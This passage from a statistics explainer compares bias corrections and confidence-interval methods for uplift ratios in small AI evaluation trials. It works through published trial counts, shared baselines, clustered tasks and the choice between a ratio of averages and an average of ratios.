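Adding one success to the baseline arm, as described earlier, avoids this problem. Audenaert gives a Poisson result that explains why. If Q is a Poisson count with mean μ, the average of 1/(Q + 1) is (1 − e^(−μ))/μ. With five expected successes (μ = 5), this average is within 0.7% of 1/μ, the value needed for an unbiased estimate. The table compares average results for the invented trial, whose true ratio is 2.

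| People per arm | Expected baseline successes | Uncorrected | Subtracting the estimated bias | Adding one baseline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 1.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 50 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last column averages over all trials, because adding a success means the ratio is defined even when the baseline has no successes. The two columns before it cover only trials with at least one baseline success.

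Subtracting the estimated bias makes the estimate worse at 2.5 expected successes. At five, it turns a 22% overestimate into a 13% underestimate, and from about ten it works well. Ratsimalahelo cites theoretical and simulation studies in which Tin's estimator was generally less biased and more efficient than its competitors. The table is consistent with that finding for larger samples, but evaluators should not assume it holds for a baseline arm with only a few successes.

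Where the subtraction works, it also reduces the spread. Ratsimalahelo gives the variance of the corrected ratio, which for independent arms is

R²(cX² + cY² + cX²cY² + 2cY⁴).

Squaring the quadratic expansion gives this expression, which omits some terms for the uncorrected ratio. It is right for the corrected ratio because the subtraction shrinks large ratios most, which cancels the missing terms. With 100 people per arm in the invented trial, the standard deviation is 0.41 for the corrected ratio and 0.44 for the uncorrected ratio.

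For the published results with the fewest successes, it makes little difference whether one subtracts the estimated bias or adds one baseline success. The RNA quantification ratio of 1.58 becomes 1.28 with the first method and 1.33 with the second. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty, since the published 95% interval is 0.57 to 4.43. For virus production, the two methods reduce the ratio from 1.54 to 1.39 and 1.40. An evaluator who averages ratios from many small trials has a good reason to correct each one, because averaging does not remove the bias. For a single trial, the uncorrected ratio and the four counts used to calculate it are more useful to a reader than a corrected ratio alone.

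## Does the formula's standard error give a trustworthy confidence interval?

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate. It works well when the estimate is roughly normally distributed, but an uplift ratio from a small trial has a very skewed distribution, and knowing its exact mean and standard deviation would not help much. In the invented trial with true rates of 50% and 25% and ten people per arm, the ratio's exact bias is 0.45 and its exact standard deviation is 1.63. If an evaluator knew both figures, they could subtract 0.45 from each observed ratio and extend the interval 3.2 (1.96 × 1.63) to either side. Among trials with at least one baseline success, this interval would contain the true ratio of 2 only 92.5% of the time. It would miss whenever exactly one person in the baseline arm and at least six in the model arm succeeded. In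 82% of the trials with at least one baseline success, the interval would also include negative values, which are impossible for a ratio of success rates.

### Symmetric and log intervals

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the standard error from the observed counts. If x of nX people succeed in the model arm and y of nY in the baseline arm, and the arms are independent, the delta method gives the ratio an estimated relative standard error of

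ĉ = √(1/x − 1/nX + 1/y − 1/nY).

The limits of the symmetric interval are the observed ratio times 1 − 1.96ĉ and 1 + 1.96ĉ. The log interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the logarithm of the ratio, and its limits are then exponentiated. Because the derivative of ln r is 1/r, the standard error of the log ratio is ĉ, so the final limits are the observed ratio divided by e^(1.96ĉ) and the observed ratio multiplied by e^(1.96ĉ).

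In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with the model and 5 of 76 without it passed the three core tasks. These counts give ĉ = 0.651 and 1.96ĉ = 1.28, so the lower symmetric limit is negative. For cell culture, 53 of 77 people with the model and 42 of 76 without it passed, and 1.96ĉ is only 0.25. The table shows both intervals beside the Koopman score intervals that Hong and colleagues published.

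| 95% interval | Three core tasks (ratio 0.79) | Cell culture (ratio 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −0.22 to 1.80 | 0.93 to 1.56 |
| Log | 0.22 to 2.83 | 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Koopman score | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.97 to 1.62 |

For cell culture, the choice of interval hardly matters. For the core tasks, the symmetric interval excludes both a doubling of the success rate and the ratio of 2.15 that the trial's planners had assumed, while the other two intervals include both.

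The symmetric interval also depends on which arm is the numerator. For the inverse ratio, baseline over model, it runs from −0.35 to 2.88. Converted back to uplift ratios, this interval includes every value above 0.35, whereas the symmetric interval computed directly for the uplift ratio ends at 1.80. The log interval doesn't depend on this choice, because inverting the ratio inverts its limits.

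A second-order expansion shows why logarithms help. If a is the relative error in X, then ln X is approximately ln μX + a − a²/2, which averages ln μX − cX²/2. The same holds for Y, and subtracting one from the other gives

bias of ln(X/Y) ≈ (cY² − cX²)/2.

Taking logs biases the estimates for both arms in the same direction, so the biases cancel in the log ratio if the arms are equally precise. At the observed rates for the core tasks, the log ratio has a bias of −0.025, or about 2.5% of the ratio, compared with about 19% for the raw ratio. Skewness also cancels if both arms have the same size and success rate. The raw ratio's distribution is never symmetric, but the log ratio's is exactly symmetric in this case because swapping the arms only changes its sign.

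In many trials, the delta method's standard error is therefore usable even though the symmetric interval is not. It describes the spread of the log ratio better than the spread of the ratio itself.

### Score intervals

The log interval calculates its standard error from the observed rates, whatever the true ratio is. A score interval instead tests each candidate ratio θ separately. It finds the pair of success rates with ratio θ that best fits the counts, calculates the standard error of X − θY from those two rates, and keeps θ if X − θY is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Wilson's interval, which Hong and colleagues use for the success rate in each arm, applies the same idea to a single rate.

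This procedure does not divide by the baseline result, so it still works when nobody in the baseline arm succeeds. For five successes out of ten against none out of ten at baseline, the score interval starts at 1.63 and has no upper limit. The log interval needs an added constant here, customarily a half added to the successes and failures in each arm. It then runs from 0.69 to 176, which includes a ratio of 1 (no uplift), even though Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided P value of 0.016 for the same counts.

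For trials this small, exact coverage is easy to calculate by adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts whose interval contains the true ratio. The table's first two rows show the invented trial at two sizes. The last row has two arms of 76 people, each with a true rate of 6.6%, similar to the core tasks.

| Trial | True ratio | Symmetric | Log | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per arm, 50% against 25% | 2 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
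| 20 per arm, 50% against 25% | 2 | 91.6% | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| 76 per arm, 6.6% in both | 1 | 89.9% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

The score figures include every trial. The symmetric and log figures leave out trials in which one of the arms has no successes. These are 5.7% of trials in the first row and about 1% or fewer in the others.

The symmetric interval misses the true ratio about twice as often as it should, and in all three rows every interval that misses lies entirely below the true ratio. This happens even though the observed ratio errs further upward than downward, because the interval's width is proportional to the observed ratio. When the observed ratio is too high, the interval is wide enough to include the true ratio, but when it is too low, the interval can be too narrow. Misses in this direction are more harmful for a safety evaluation, because the evaluator would report an upper limit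 that the true uplift exceeds.

The log interval is wider than necessary in these examples. With ten people per arm, every log interval that misses the true ratio lies below it. The score interval's misses are more evenly split, with 3.4% of intervals below the true ratio and 2.3% above. Its coverage is close to 95% but isn't guaranteed to reach it.

### Fieller's interval

Score intervals of this kind apply to success rates. For averages, such as the graded plans in Anthropic's trials, the classic method is Fieller's. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, derives it from the fact that X − θY is normal if X and Y are, and has a mean of zero when θ is the true ratio. Dividing by its estimated standard error gives

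T = (X − θY) / √(σX² − 2θσXY + θ²σY²),

where σX² and σY² are the estimated variances of the two results and σXY is their covariance. The interval consists of every θ for which T lies between −t and t, where t is 1.96 for large samples and somewhat more for small ones. Squaring the condition produces a quadratic in θ. For independent arms its solutions are

(X/Y) × [1 ± t√(ĉX² + ĉY² − t²ĉX²ĉY²)] / (1 − t²ĉY²).

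When ĉY is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the product inside the square root is negligible, which leaves the symmetric delta interval. As ĉY approaches 1/t, or 0.51, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the upper limit grows without bound. Above 0.51, the baseline is not significantly different from zero and the interval has no upper limit. For success counts in a large arm, this happens with three or fewer baseline successes. In an arm of ten, it happens with one or two, which occurs in 47% of the invented trials.

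von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain these cases with a picture. Put the baseline result on the horizontal axis and the model result on the vertical axis. A ratio is then the slope of a line through the origin. Draw an ellipse around the observed pair of results, with its size and shape set by t and the estimated variances and covariance, and then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch it. Their slopes are Fieller's limits.

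If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, a baseline of zero is plausible, and the wedge between the lines includes the vertical direction, where the slope is infinite. The interval then excludes only a bounded range of ratios. For quantities that can't be negative, this means it has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, both results could plausibly be zero, and the interval excludes no ratio. Von Luxburg and Franz prove that this construction gives exact coverage for normal data if the unbounded intervals are counted.

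Success rates in small trials are not close enough to normal for Fieller's interval to work well. For cell culture, Fieller's interval runs from 0.97 to 1.62, the same as the score interval. For the core tasks, it runs from 0.04 to 5.56, more than twice as wide as the score interval. Both methods test whether X − θY has mean zero, but they use different variances. If the true ratio were 5, the best-fitting baseline rate would be about 2%, and the expected number of baseline successes would be 1.5, but five occurred. The score interval therefore excludes 5. Fieller's interval includes it because it uses the much larger variance at the observed baseline rate of 6.6%.

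A cruder method needs fewer assumptions. It calculates a 97.5% interval for each arm, then divides the model arm's lower limit by the baseline's upper limit, and the model arm's upper limit by the baseline's lower limit. von Luxburg and Franz point out that people have long used this shortcut without justification, and prove that it is valid. Each arm's interval misses the true value at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time, and when both are right the true ratio must lie between the calculated limits. The resulting interval is less precise, however. For five of ten in the model arm and none of ten in the baseline, exact binomial intervals give a lower limit of 0.45, compared with 1.63 from the score interval.

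### Why some intervals need no upper limit

Gleser and Hwang showed in 1987 that any method that always produces bounded intervals for such a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated coverage. Franz describes this result along with later work. Evaluators may still prefer a method that always gives two numbers, because an interval without an upper end looks like a failure of the method.

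If the true model rate stays fixed while the true baseline rate shrinks towards zero, the true ratio grows without limit. The data hardly change, because a trial of ten people looks much the same whether the baseline rate is 0.1% or 0.01%. The method's upper limits therefore stay in about the same range while the true ratio rises above it.

With ten people per arm, the log interval with half added to each count has an upper limit of at most 316, reached when everyone in the model arm succeeds and nobody in the baseline arm does. If the true rates are 50% and 0.1%, the true ratio is 500, so this nominal 95% interval never contains it. The score interval avoids this problem by having no upper limit when the baseline arm has no successes, which would happen in 99% of these trials.

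The result concerns the worst case over all possible true values, so it arguably matters only if the true baseline could be very close to zero. That is implausible for most of the laboratory trial. In cell culture, for example, 42 of 76 people passed, so a true baseline rate of 0.1% is not credible. Franz accepts methods that give bounded intervals if the denominator is clearly different from zero, and suggests that its relative standard error should be below 1/3 for 95% intervals. When successes are rare, this means about nine of them in the baseline arm. In the laboratory trial, virus production narrowly meets this criterion (0.31), but RNA quantification and the core tasks do not (0.43).

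The reply is much weaker for the tasks that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, which almost nobody completes without AI. An evaluator who chooses such a task gets a baseline near zero, so small trials will often be unable to put an upper limit on the ratio. They can still give a lower limit, which is enough to show that the model helps.

Selective reporting can also lower coverage. Fieller's 95% coverage is an average over all trials, including those whose interval excludes no ratio and therefore contains the true one. Franz notes that if evaluators publish a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the coverage of the published intervals can be arbitrarily low. Franz also cites a proposal to state 100% confidence when the interval excludes no ratio and 95% otherwise, even if the interval has a lower limit but no upper one. A simpler safeguard is to decide before the trial to publish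 the interval whatever its form.

### Delta, Fieller and bootstrap intervals in simulations

Franz compared methods on simulated pairs of normal measurements, with samples of 20 and 500 pairs and a range of relative errors. Fieller's intervals always had coverage close to 95%. The symmetric delta interval was accurate where the denominator was usually significantly different from zero, and failed elsewhere. Varying the correlation between numerator and denominator from −0.99 to 0.99 made almost no difference.

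The methods can give very different limits when the denominator is only just significant. In one such published dataset that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method gave an upper limit below 10.

Two common shortcuts did worse than the delta method. The first treats the denominator as known exactly, so its standard error includes only the sampling error in the model arm. This was inaccurate whenever the denominator had a larger relative error than the numerator, even if both were small. In the invented trial, where the baseline contributes three quarters of the variance, this shortcut would halve the standard error. The second calculates a ratio for each participant and averages the ratios. In these simulations, its coverage got worse with larger samples because the interval narrowed around a biased value.

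Bootstrap intervals replace the formula with resampling. The standard version draws many new samples from the observed participants, with replacement, and calculates the ratio in each. The middle 95% of these ratios form the interval, sometimes after an adjustment for bias and skewness. In Franz's simulations, this worked and failed in the same cases as the delta method. Hwang's version resamples Fieller's T instead of the ratio and then solves the same quadratic. It can produce unbounded intervals, and it performed as well as Fieller's method with 20 pairs or more. Below 15 pairs, both kinds of bootstrap had slightly too little coverage.

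With success counts, the standard bootstrap runs into division by zero. If one of ten people in the baseline arm succeeds, 35% of the resamples contain no baseline success. Discarding those resamples gives a bounded interval that hides the problem. If nobody succeeds, every resample has a baseline of zero and the method gives no information.

von Luxburg and Franz tested skewed data as well, with samples of 20, 100 and 1,000 and a target of 90%. When one of the two variables was exponential, Fieller's intervals were still slightly cautious even with samples of 20. Averages of 20 values are much closer to normal than the values themselves, so moderately skewed grades should not cause much trouble. The picture changed completely for distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no variance, but a grade between 0% and 100% can't have such tails.

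Ratsimalahelo reports coverage between 94.5% and 95.1% for both delta and Fieller intervals with 25 normal observations. This was an easy case, since the denominator was 25 standard errors from zero. For lognormal data, coverage in the same simulation was as low as 81% with 25 observations and only 86% to 92% with 1,000. These lower figures are doubtful because something in the simulation probably went wrong. Its intervals for normal data are as wide with 1,000 observations as with 25, when they should be about six times narrower.

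### Evidence from AI evaluations

Two recent papers tested intervals on data like those from AI benchmarks, where the sample consists of questions instead of people. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises intervals that rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. The researchers drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one were accurate at every size.

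The Bayesian interval's success is less impressive than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed, which guarantees correct average coverage. Wilson's interval did well without that advantage. When the true rates came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. Another limitation for uplift studies is that only a tenth of the simulated rates were below 10%, where the baselines of hard tasks tend to lie.

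Bowyer and colleagues examined the difference between two models' success rates and the odds ratio, but not the ratio of the rates. The standard interval for the difference had far too little coverage in small samples, while intervals from Fisher's exact test had too much.

The published P value of 0.059 for cell culture comes from Fisher's exact test, which is conservative. The z-test that Hong and colleagues had originally planned would have given 0.042. Switching tests made sense for outcomes with only five successes in an arm, but cell culture had 42 and 53 successes, enough for the z-test to be reasonable. The result is therefore closer to the usual threshold than the published P value suggests. Still, 0.042 would be weak evidence of an effect, because the study tested five outcomes without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

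*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses an interval suited to the type and amount of data. Its choices are based on simulations with 15 to 100 items, including samples drawn from real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every setting. For paired pass-or-fail data, no bootstrap interval reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for a single success rate. The two papers disagree about paired comparisons, where Arawjo found that a simple adjusted interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues.

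The package does not calculate intervals for ratios, and Arawjo has not yet validated its comparisons between separate groups, the design most uplift trials use. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A minimum sample size like this would not make an uplift ratio reliable, because 15 people with a true success rate of 5% produce less than one success on average.

### Bayesian intervals and pooled tasks

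A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each success rate before the trial, and updates it with the counts. With a uniform prior, y successes among n people give a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1. An analyst can draw many pairs of rates from the two arms' distributions, divide one rate by the other in each pair, and take the middle 95% of the ratios. The resulting interval is about 0.24 to 2.7 for the core tasks and 0.97 to 1.61 for cell culture. Both are very close to the score intervals.

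The average of those ratios is less dependable. If the baseline arm has y successes, with y at least 1, the posterior mean of the ratio is

(x + 1)/(nX + 2) × (nY + 1)/y.

For five successes out of ten against a baseline of one out of ten, the mean of the ratio is 5.5. With no baseline successes, the mean is infinite because the distribution of the baseline rate has positive density at zero, as a normally distributed denominator does. A simulation would still give a finite mean, but it would vary wildly between runs. With one baseline success, the mean is finite but the variance is still infinite.

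Medians and other quantiles remain finite. For five successes out of ten against none out of ten, the median ratio is 8 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.45 to 217. The lower limit is similar to the score interval's 1.63. The upper limit comes almost entirely from the prior, because the counts alone don't set one. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and raises the upper limit to about 10,000. A report that gives a Bayesian interval with no baseline successes should therefore state the prior, and preferably also give the result under a second prior.

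Priors can also link several tasks, as in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). Their model gives each task its own effect, measured in log odds, and treats the five effects as draws from a common distribution. It estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. Each task's estimate then moves towards the common average, and the estimates for tasks with few successes move furthest.

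Pooling narrows the interval for the core tasks. The model's interval is 0.69 to 2.35, so the upper end is 3.4 times the lower end, compared with 11 times for the score interval. The extra precision comes from the other results and from assuming that nothing known in advance distinguishes one task's effect from another's. The participants' transcripts give reason to doubt that assumption, and if it is wrong, the interval is too narrow for any particular task.

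Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Including participant skill improved the score from −362.7 to −309.0. Pooling the tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0, so the trial offers little evidence for or against pooling. The estimate for a "typical" task extrapolates to a new task drawn from the same distribution. Five tasks provide little information about how widely such effects vary, so the prior for that spread is important.

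The upper limit of 2.62 for this typical task matches the score interval's upper limit for the core sequence only by coincidence. Only the typical-task limit depends on the pooling assumption.

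## What changes when scores are graded or the two arms share tasks or people?

For a pass-or-fail outcome, the success rate and the number of people determine the standard error. An average grade is different, because a group can average 25% with every plan near 25% or with a mixture of excellent and worthless plans. Its relative standard error therefore depends on the observed spread between people:

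c = s/(g√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the individual grades, g is their average and n is the number of people. The formulas for the bias, the variance and the log interval then apply without change.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a ratio of 2.53 (63% ± 13% against 25% ± 13%), but neither the card nor Anthropic's later article defines "±". The author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes stating whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The table shows the calculations for three possible meanings of "±" with nine people per arm.

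| Meaning of "±" | cX | cY | Bias | Standard error of the ratio | 95% log interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.76–3.65 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.45–4.43 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.42 | 0.85–7.57 |

The model clearly helped on the first reading, but on the last the trial could not rule out a ratio of 1. The second-order formulas would also be unreliable on the last reading, because the baseline's relative standard error would be above 0.5.

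The rest of the card doesn't settle what "±" means in the planning trial. It gives Claude Opus 4 a harmless response rate of 98.43% ± 0.30% on a different test, and that "±" cannot be a standard deviation, since pass-or-fail results at such a rate have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative, because it gives an average of 50% ± 21% for one group with the model in an earlier round of the planning trial. With eight people scored from 0% to 100%, the standard error of the average cannot exceed 18.9 points, even if half score 0% and half score 100%. The card gives no group size, but Anthropic put eight people in each of three groups in a related trial. If the earlier groups were about as large, "±" was not a standard error, though it could still be half the width of an interval. The calculations below treat it as a standard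 deviation, the more favourable of the two remaining readings.

On that reading, the bias of 0.08 is small compared with the standard error of 0.47, and the baseline arm contributes 86% of the variance. With pass-or-fail results and a success rate of 25%, the baseline arm would have needed about 100 people to match the precision it got from nine graded plans.

The exact group size has little effect on the interval, which is 1.72–3.73 with eight people per arm and 1.79–3.58 with ten. The bigger problem is that such small groups give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If grades are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 13 points in a sample of nine is compatible with a true value from 9 to 25 points, so the baseline's relative standard error could be from 0.12 to 0.33. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, here about 2.2, which widens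 the interval to 1.67–3.82.

Simulations suggest that the formulas work fairly well at this level of precision. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) tested intervals for the percentage change between two arms of an online experiment, which is the ratio minus one. In two of its cases with 20 people per arm, the baseline's relative standard error was 0.22, slightly higher than in the planning trial. Coverage in these two cases was 93.2% and 94.0% for the symmetric delta interval, and 94.0% and 95.4% for Fieller's.

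However, evaluators should not copy the bias correction that Deng and colleagues recommend. Their algorithm adds the estimated bias to the ratio instead of subtracting it, which roughly doubles the bias. Coverage still improved in both cases, probably because symmetric intervals that miss the true ratio tend to lie below it, so moving them up makes some of them include it.

### Arms that share tasks or people

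In the same trial, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, with a log interval of 1.16–2.49. The trial gives reasonable evidence that the two models differ, even though this interval overlaps widely with the 1.76–3.65 for Claude Opus 4. Comparing the models directly gives a ratio of 1.50, with an interval of 1.21–1.87. This comparison is more precise than the separate intervals suggest because both ratios use the same baseline group, which gives their logarithms a correlation of about 0.83.

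Shared tasks have a similar effect within a single ratio. Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an older baseline model and runs both 100 times on each of ten tasks.

| Task | Baseline success rate | New model's success rate | Ratio | New model − 2 × baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.00 | 30 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 4.00 | 30 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 2.50 | 10 |
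| 5 | 25% | 70% | 2.80 | 20 |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | −10 |
| 7 | 35% | 80% | 2.29 | 10 |
| 8 | 40% | 60% | 1.50 | −20 |
| 9 | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | −20 |
| 10 | 70% | 90% | 1.29 | −50 |
| Average | 30% | 60% | 2.76 | 0 |

The averages give an uplift ratio of 2. If the ten tasks are a sample from a larger set, the spread between tasks gives relative standard errors of 0.11 for the new model and 0.21 for the baseline. The same tasks are hard for both models, so a sample with unusually hard tasks lowers both averages, and much of the error cancels in the ratio.

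To estimate the covariance, we multiply each task's two deviations from the averages. For task 1, this gives (40 − 60) × (5 − 30) = 500. The ten products add up to 3,050. Dividing by 9 gives the covariance between the two scores on a single task, 339, and dividing that by 10 gives the covariance between the two averages, 33.9. The formulas use this last number divided by the product of the averages, 33.9/(60 × 30) = 0.019, which is the term ρ·cX·cY with ρ equal to 0.82.

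| | Bias | Standard error | 95% log interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance ignored | 0.09 | 0.47 | 1.26–3.17 |
| Covariance included | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.54–2.60 |

Ignoring the covariance here makes the estimated variance three times too large. The evaluator loses as much precision as tripling the number of tasks would provide.

The table's last column gives a shorter way to compute the standard error. It lists each task's new score minus the ratio times its baseline score. These differences have a standard deviation of 25.4 points. Dividing that by √10 and by the baseline average of 30 gives the same standard error of 0.27 without a separate covariance.

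Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of pairing for differences between two models and calls it a "free" reduction in variance. Arawjo also prefers paired comparisons, because they cancel noise that the two conditions share. People can be paired too, but only if each person works both with and without the model. Ten pairs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. An observed value of 0.82 is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.95, so a t multiplier with nine degrees of freedom (2.26) is safer than 1.96 and widens the interval to 1.48–2.71.

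### Why 1,000 runs on ten tasks are not 1,000 trials

In the example, each model has 1,000 runs, and the baseline succeeds in 300 and the new model in 600. An evaluator who treated every run as an independent trial would get a standard error of 0.11 and an interval of 1.80–2.23, less than half as wide as the interval based on tasks. This is too narrow for any claim about new tasks, because another run of task 1 gives no information about a task outside the set.

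The correction follows from counting covariances. Let K be the number of tasks and m the number of runs on each. Let τ² be the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and σ² the average variance of single runs within a task. Each run has a variance of τ² + σ². Two runs of the same task have a covariance of τ², because they share that task's difficulty, and runs of different tasks have none. Each task contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of the overall average is

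K[m(τ² + σ²) + m(m − 1)τ²]/(Km)².

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, τ²/(τ² + σ²). Substituting it gives

variance = (τ² + σ²)/(Km) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The first factor is the variance for Km independent runs. The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people by neighbourhood.

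In the example, the baseline success rates of the ten tasks have a variance of 0.039. Chance variation between runs accounts for 0.002 of this, which leaves τ² = 0.037. With σ² = 0.177, the ICC is 0.17 and the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.17, or about 18. The new model happens to have the same ICC. Multiplying the pooled relative standard errors of 0.026 and 0.048 by √18 gives the 0.11 and 0.21 already used for the two models. The 1,000 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 55 independent runs would.

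If both models face the same tasks, applying the design effect alone overcorrects. It multiplies the pooled variance of the ratio by about 18, but including the covariance brings that factor down to six. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) avoids this by calculating the ICC from paired differences instead of from each condition separately. For a ratio, the remainders in the last column of the task table take the place of the paired differences.

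Running the same tasks more times soon stops helping. The next table shows the standard error of the baseline average for different ways of allocating the runs, calculated from the example's variances.

| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 6.2 |
| 10 × unlimited | 6.1 |
| 50 × 20 | 3.0 |
| 100 × 10 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.5 |

Miller introduced this approach to language model evaluation by treating the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen set. Accounting for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. With ten questions per group, the MGSM factor implies an ICC of about 0.28. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question.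 The software package *evalci* (2026) now implements these methods. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors assumes many groups, and with ten equal-sized groups it gives a result about 5% too low.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the problem on simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Both of their analyses gave an average of 0.48, but the standard error was 0.025 when they pooled all 400 runs and 0.073 when they kept the tasks separate. As they added runs, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the one that kept tasks separate levelled off.

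### Which population the interval describes

A narrower interval is correct if the question concerns only these ten tasks, because their difficulty is then fixed and only the runs vary by chance. The standard error is then 0.10 and the interval is 1.81–2.21, slightly narrower than even the pooled one. The covariance is also zero, because separate runs of two models have independent errors. Subtracting the covariance between tasks from a variance that includes only run noise would mix two questions, and in this example it would give a negative variance.

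Some recent papers report both kinds of uncertainty. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gives one set of standard errors for repeating the same evaluation and another clustered by task. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design with three runs per task, resamples tasks and then the runs within each task. Its interval is narrower when the set of tasks is held fixed.

Developers usually make claims about more than the tasks they tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic averaged ten trials on each of 45 software problems, and the model solved 21 of the 45. The company wanted to know whether the model could reliably complete most tasks of a certain length, not just these 45. The standard error would be 2.4 percentage points if all 450 attempts counted as independent. If the model solved each problem either in all ten trials or in none, the standard error would be 7.4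 points. The total score does not show where the correct standard error lies between these two values.

Scores may vary by person as well as by task, and a claim about new people and new questions has to include both sources of variation. If the ICC within a person is only 0.05, ten people who each answer 100 questions provide as much information as about 168 independent answers. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a comparable limit in rankings of AI agents. The results depended on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Where the small number of scaffolds limited a ranking's reliability, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised that reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

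The number of successes is therefore a poor guide to whether the second-order formulas are accurate for clustered data. Although 300 baseline successes would be ample by the earlier standards, the baseline's relative standard error of 0.21 is what about 16 independent successes would give. At that level, the formula noticeably understates the spread of a ratio of independent counts. Meeting Cochran's condition of 0.1 would take about 43 tasks like these, and no number of extra runs on the original ten would be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that an effective sample size is only a first approximation, so putting the 16 into an exact binomial calculation would not give an exact answer.

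When tasks have unequal numbers of runs, the overall success rate is itself a ratio of average successes per task to average runs per task. Deng and colleagues apply the delta method to this ratio too. In their simulation of 1,000 groups of very different sizes, the true standard deviation of the average was 0.0090. The delta method estimated 0.0091, while treating all observations as independent gave 0.0052.

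### A ratio of averages or an average of ratios

The same simulation shows how much the weighting of groups can matter. The average over all observations was 0.667, but a standard multilevel model, which in effect weights the groups equally, gave 0.547. The model estimates a different quantity, and its result was lower because larger groups had higher scores.

Uplift ratios involve the same choice. In the ten-task example, dividing the averages gives 2.00, which means the new model succeeds twice as often across the whole set. Averaging the ten separate ratios gives 2.76, which is the average factor by which success changes on a task, with every task counting equally.

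The ratio of averages is also an average of the separate ratios, but weighted by the baseline rates. Task 1, with a baseline of 5%, gets a weight of 1/60, and task 10, with a baseline of 70%, gets almost a quarter. Easy tasks therefore dominate the ratio of averages, and the eightfold increase on task 1 barely affects it. This is a drawback if the hard tasks matter most for safety.

The equal-weight average of ratios has a worse problem, because it depends most on the least precisely estimated ratios. If task 1 had three baseline successes in 100 runs instead of five, its ratio would rise from 8 to 13.3. The average of ratios would rise from 2.76 to 3.30, but the ratio of averages only from 2.00 to 2.01. The spread between tasks gives the average of ratios a standard error of 0.63, compared with 0.27 for the ratio of averages. Averaging also does not remove the upward bias in each task's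 ratio, which for task 1 is more than a quarter of the true ratio.

With fewer runs, the average of ratios is often undefined because at least one task has no baseline successes. If each task had ten baseline runs and the true rates were those in the table, this would happen in 83% of evaluations. Dropping such tasks would tend to remove the hardest ones, where the model may help most. The ratio of averages would still have about 30 baseline successes in its denominator.

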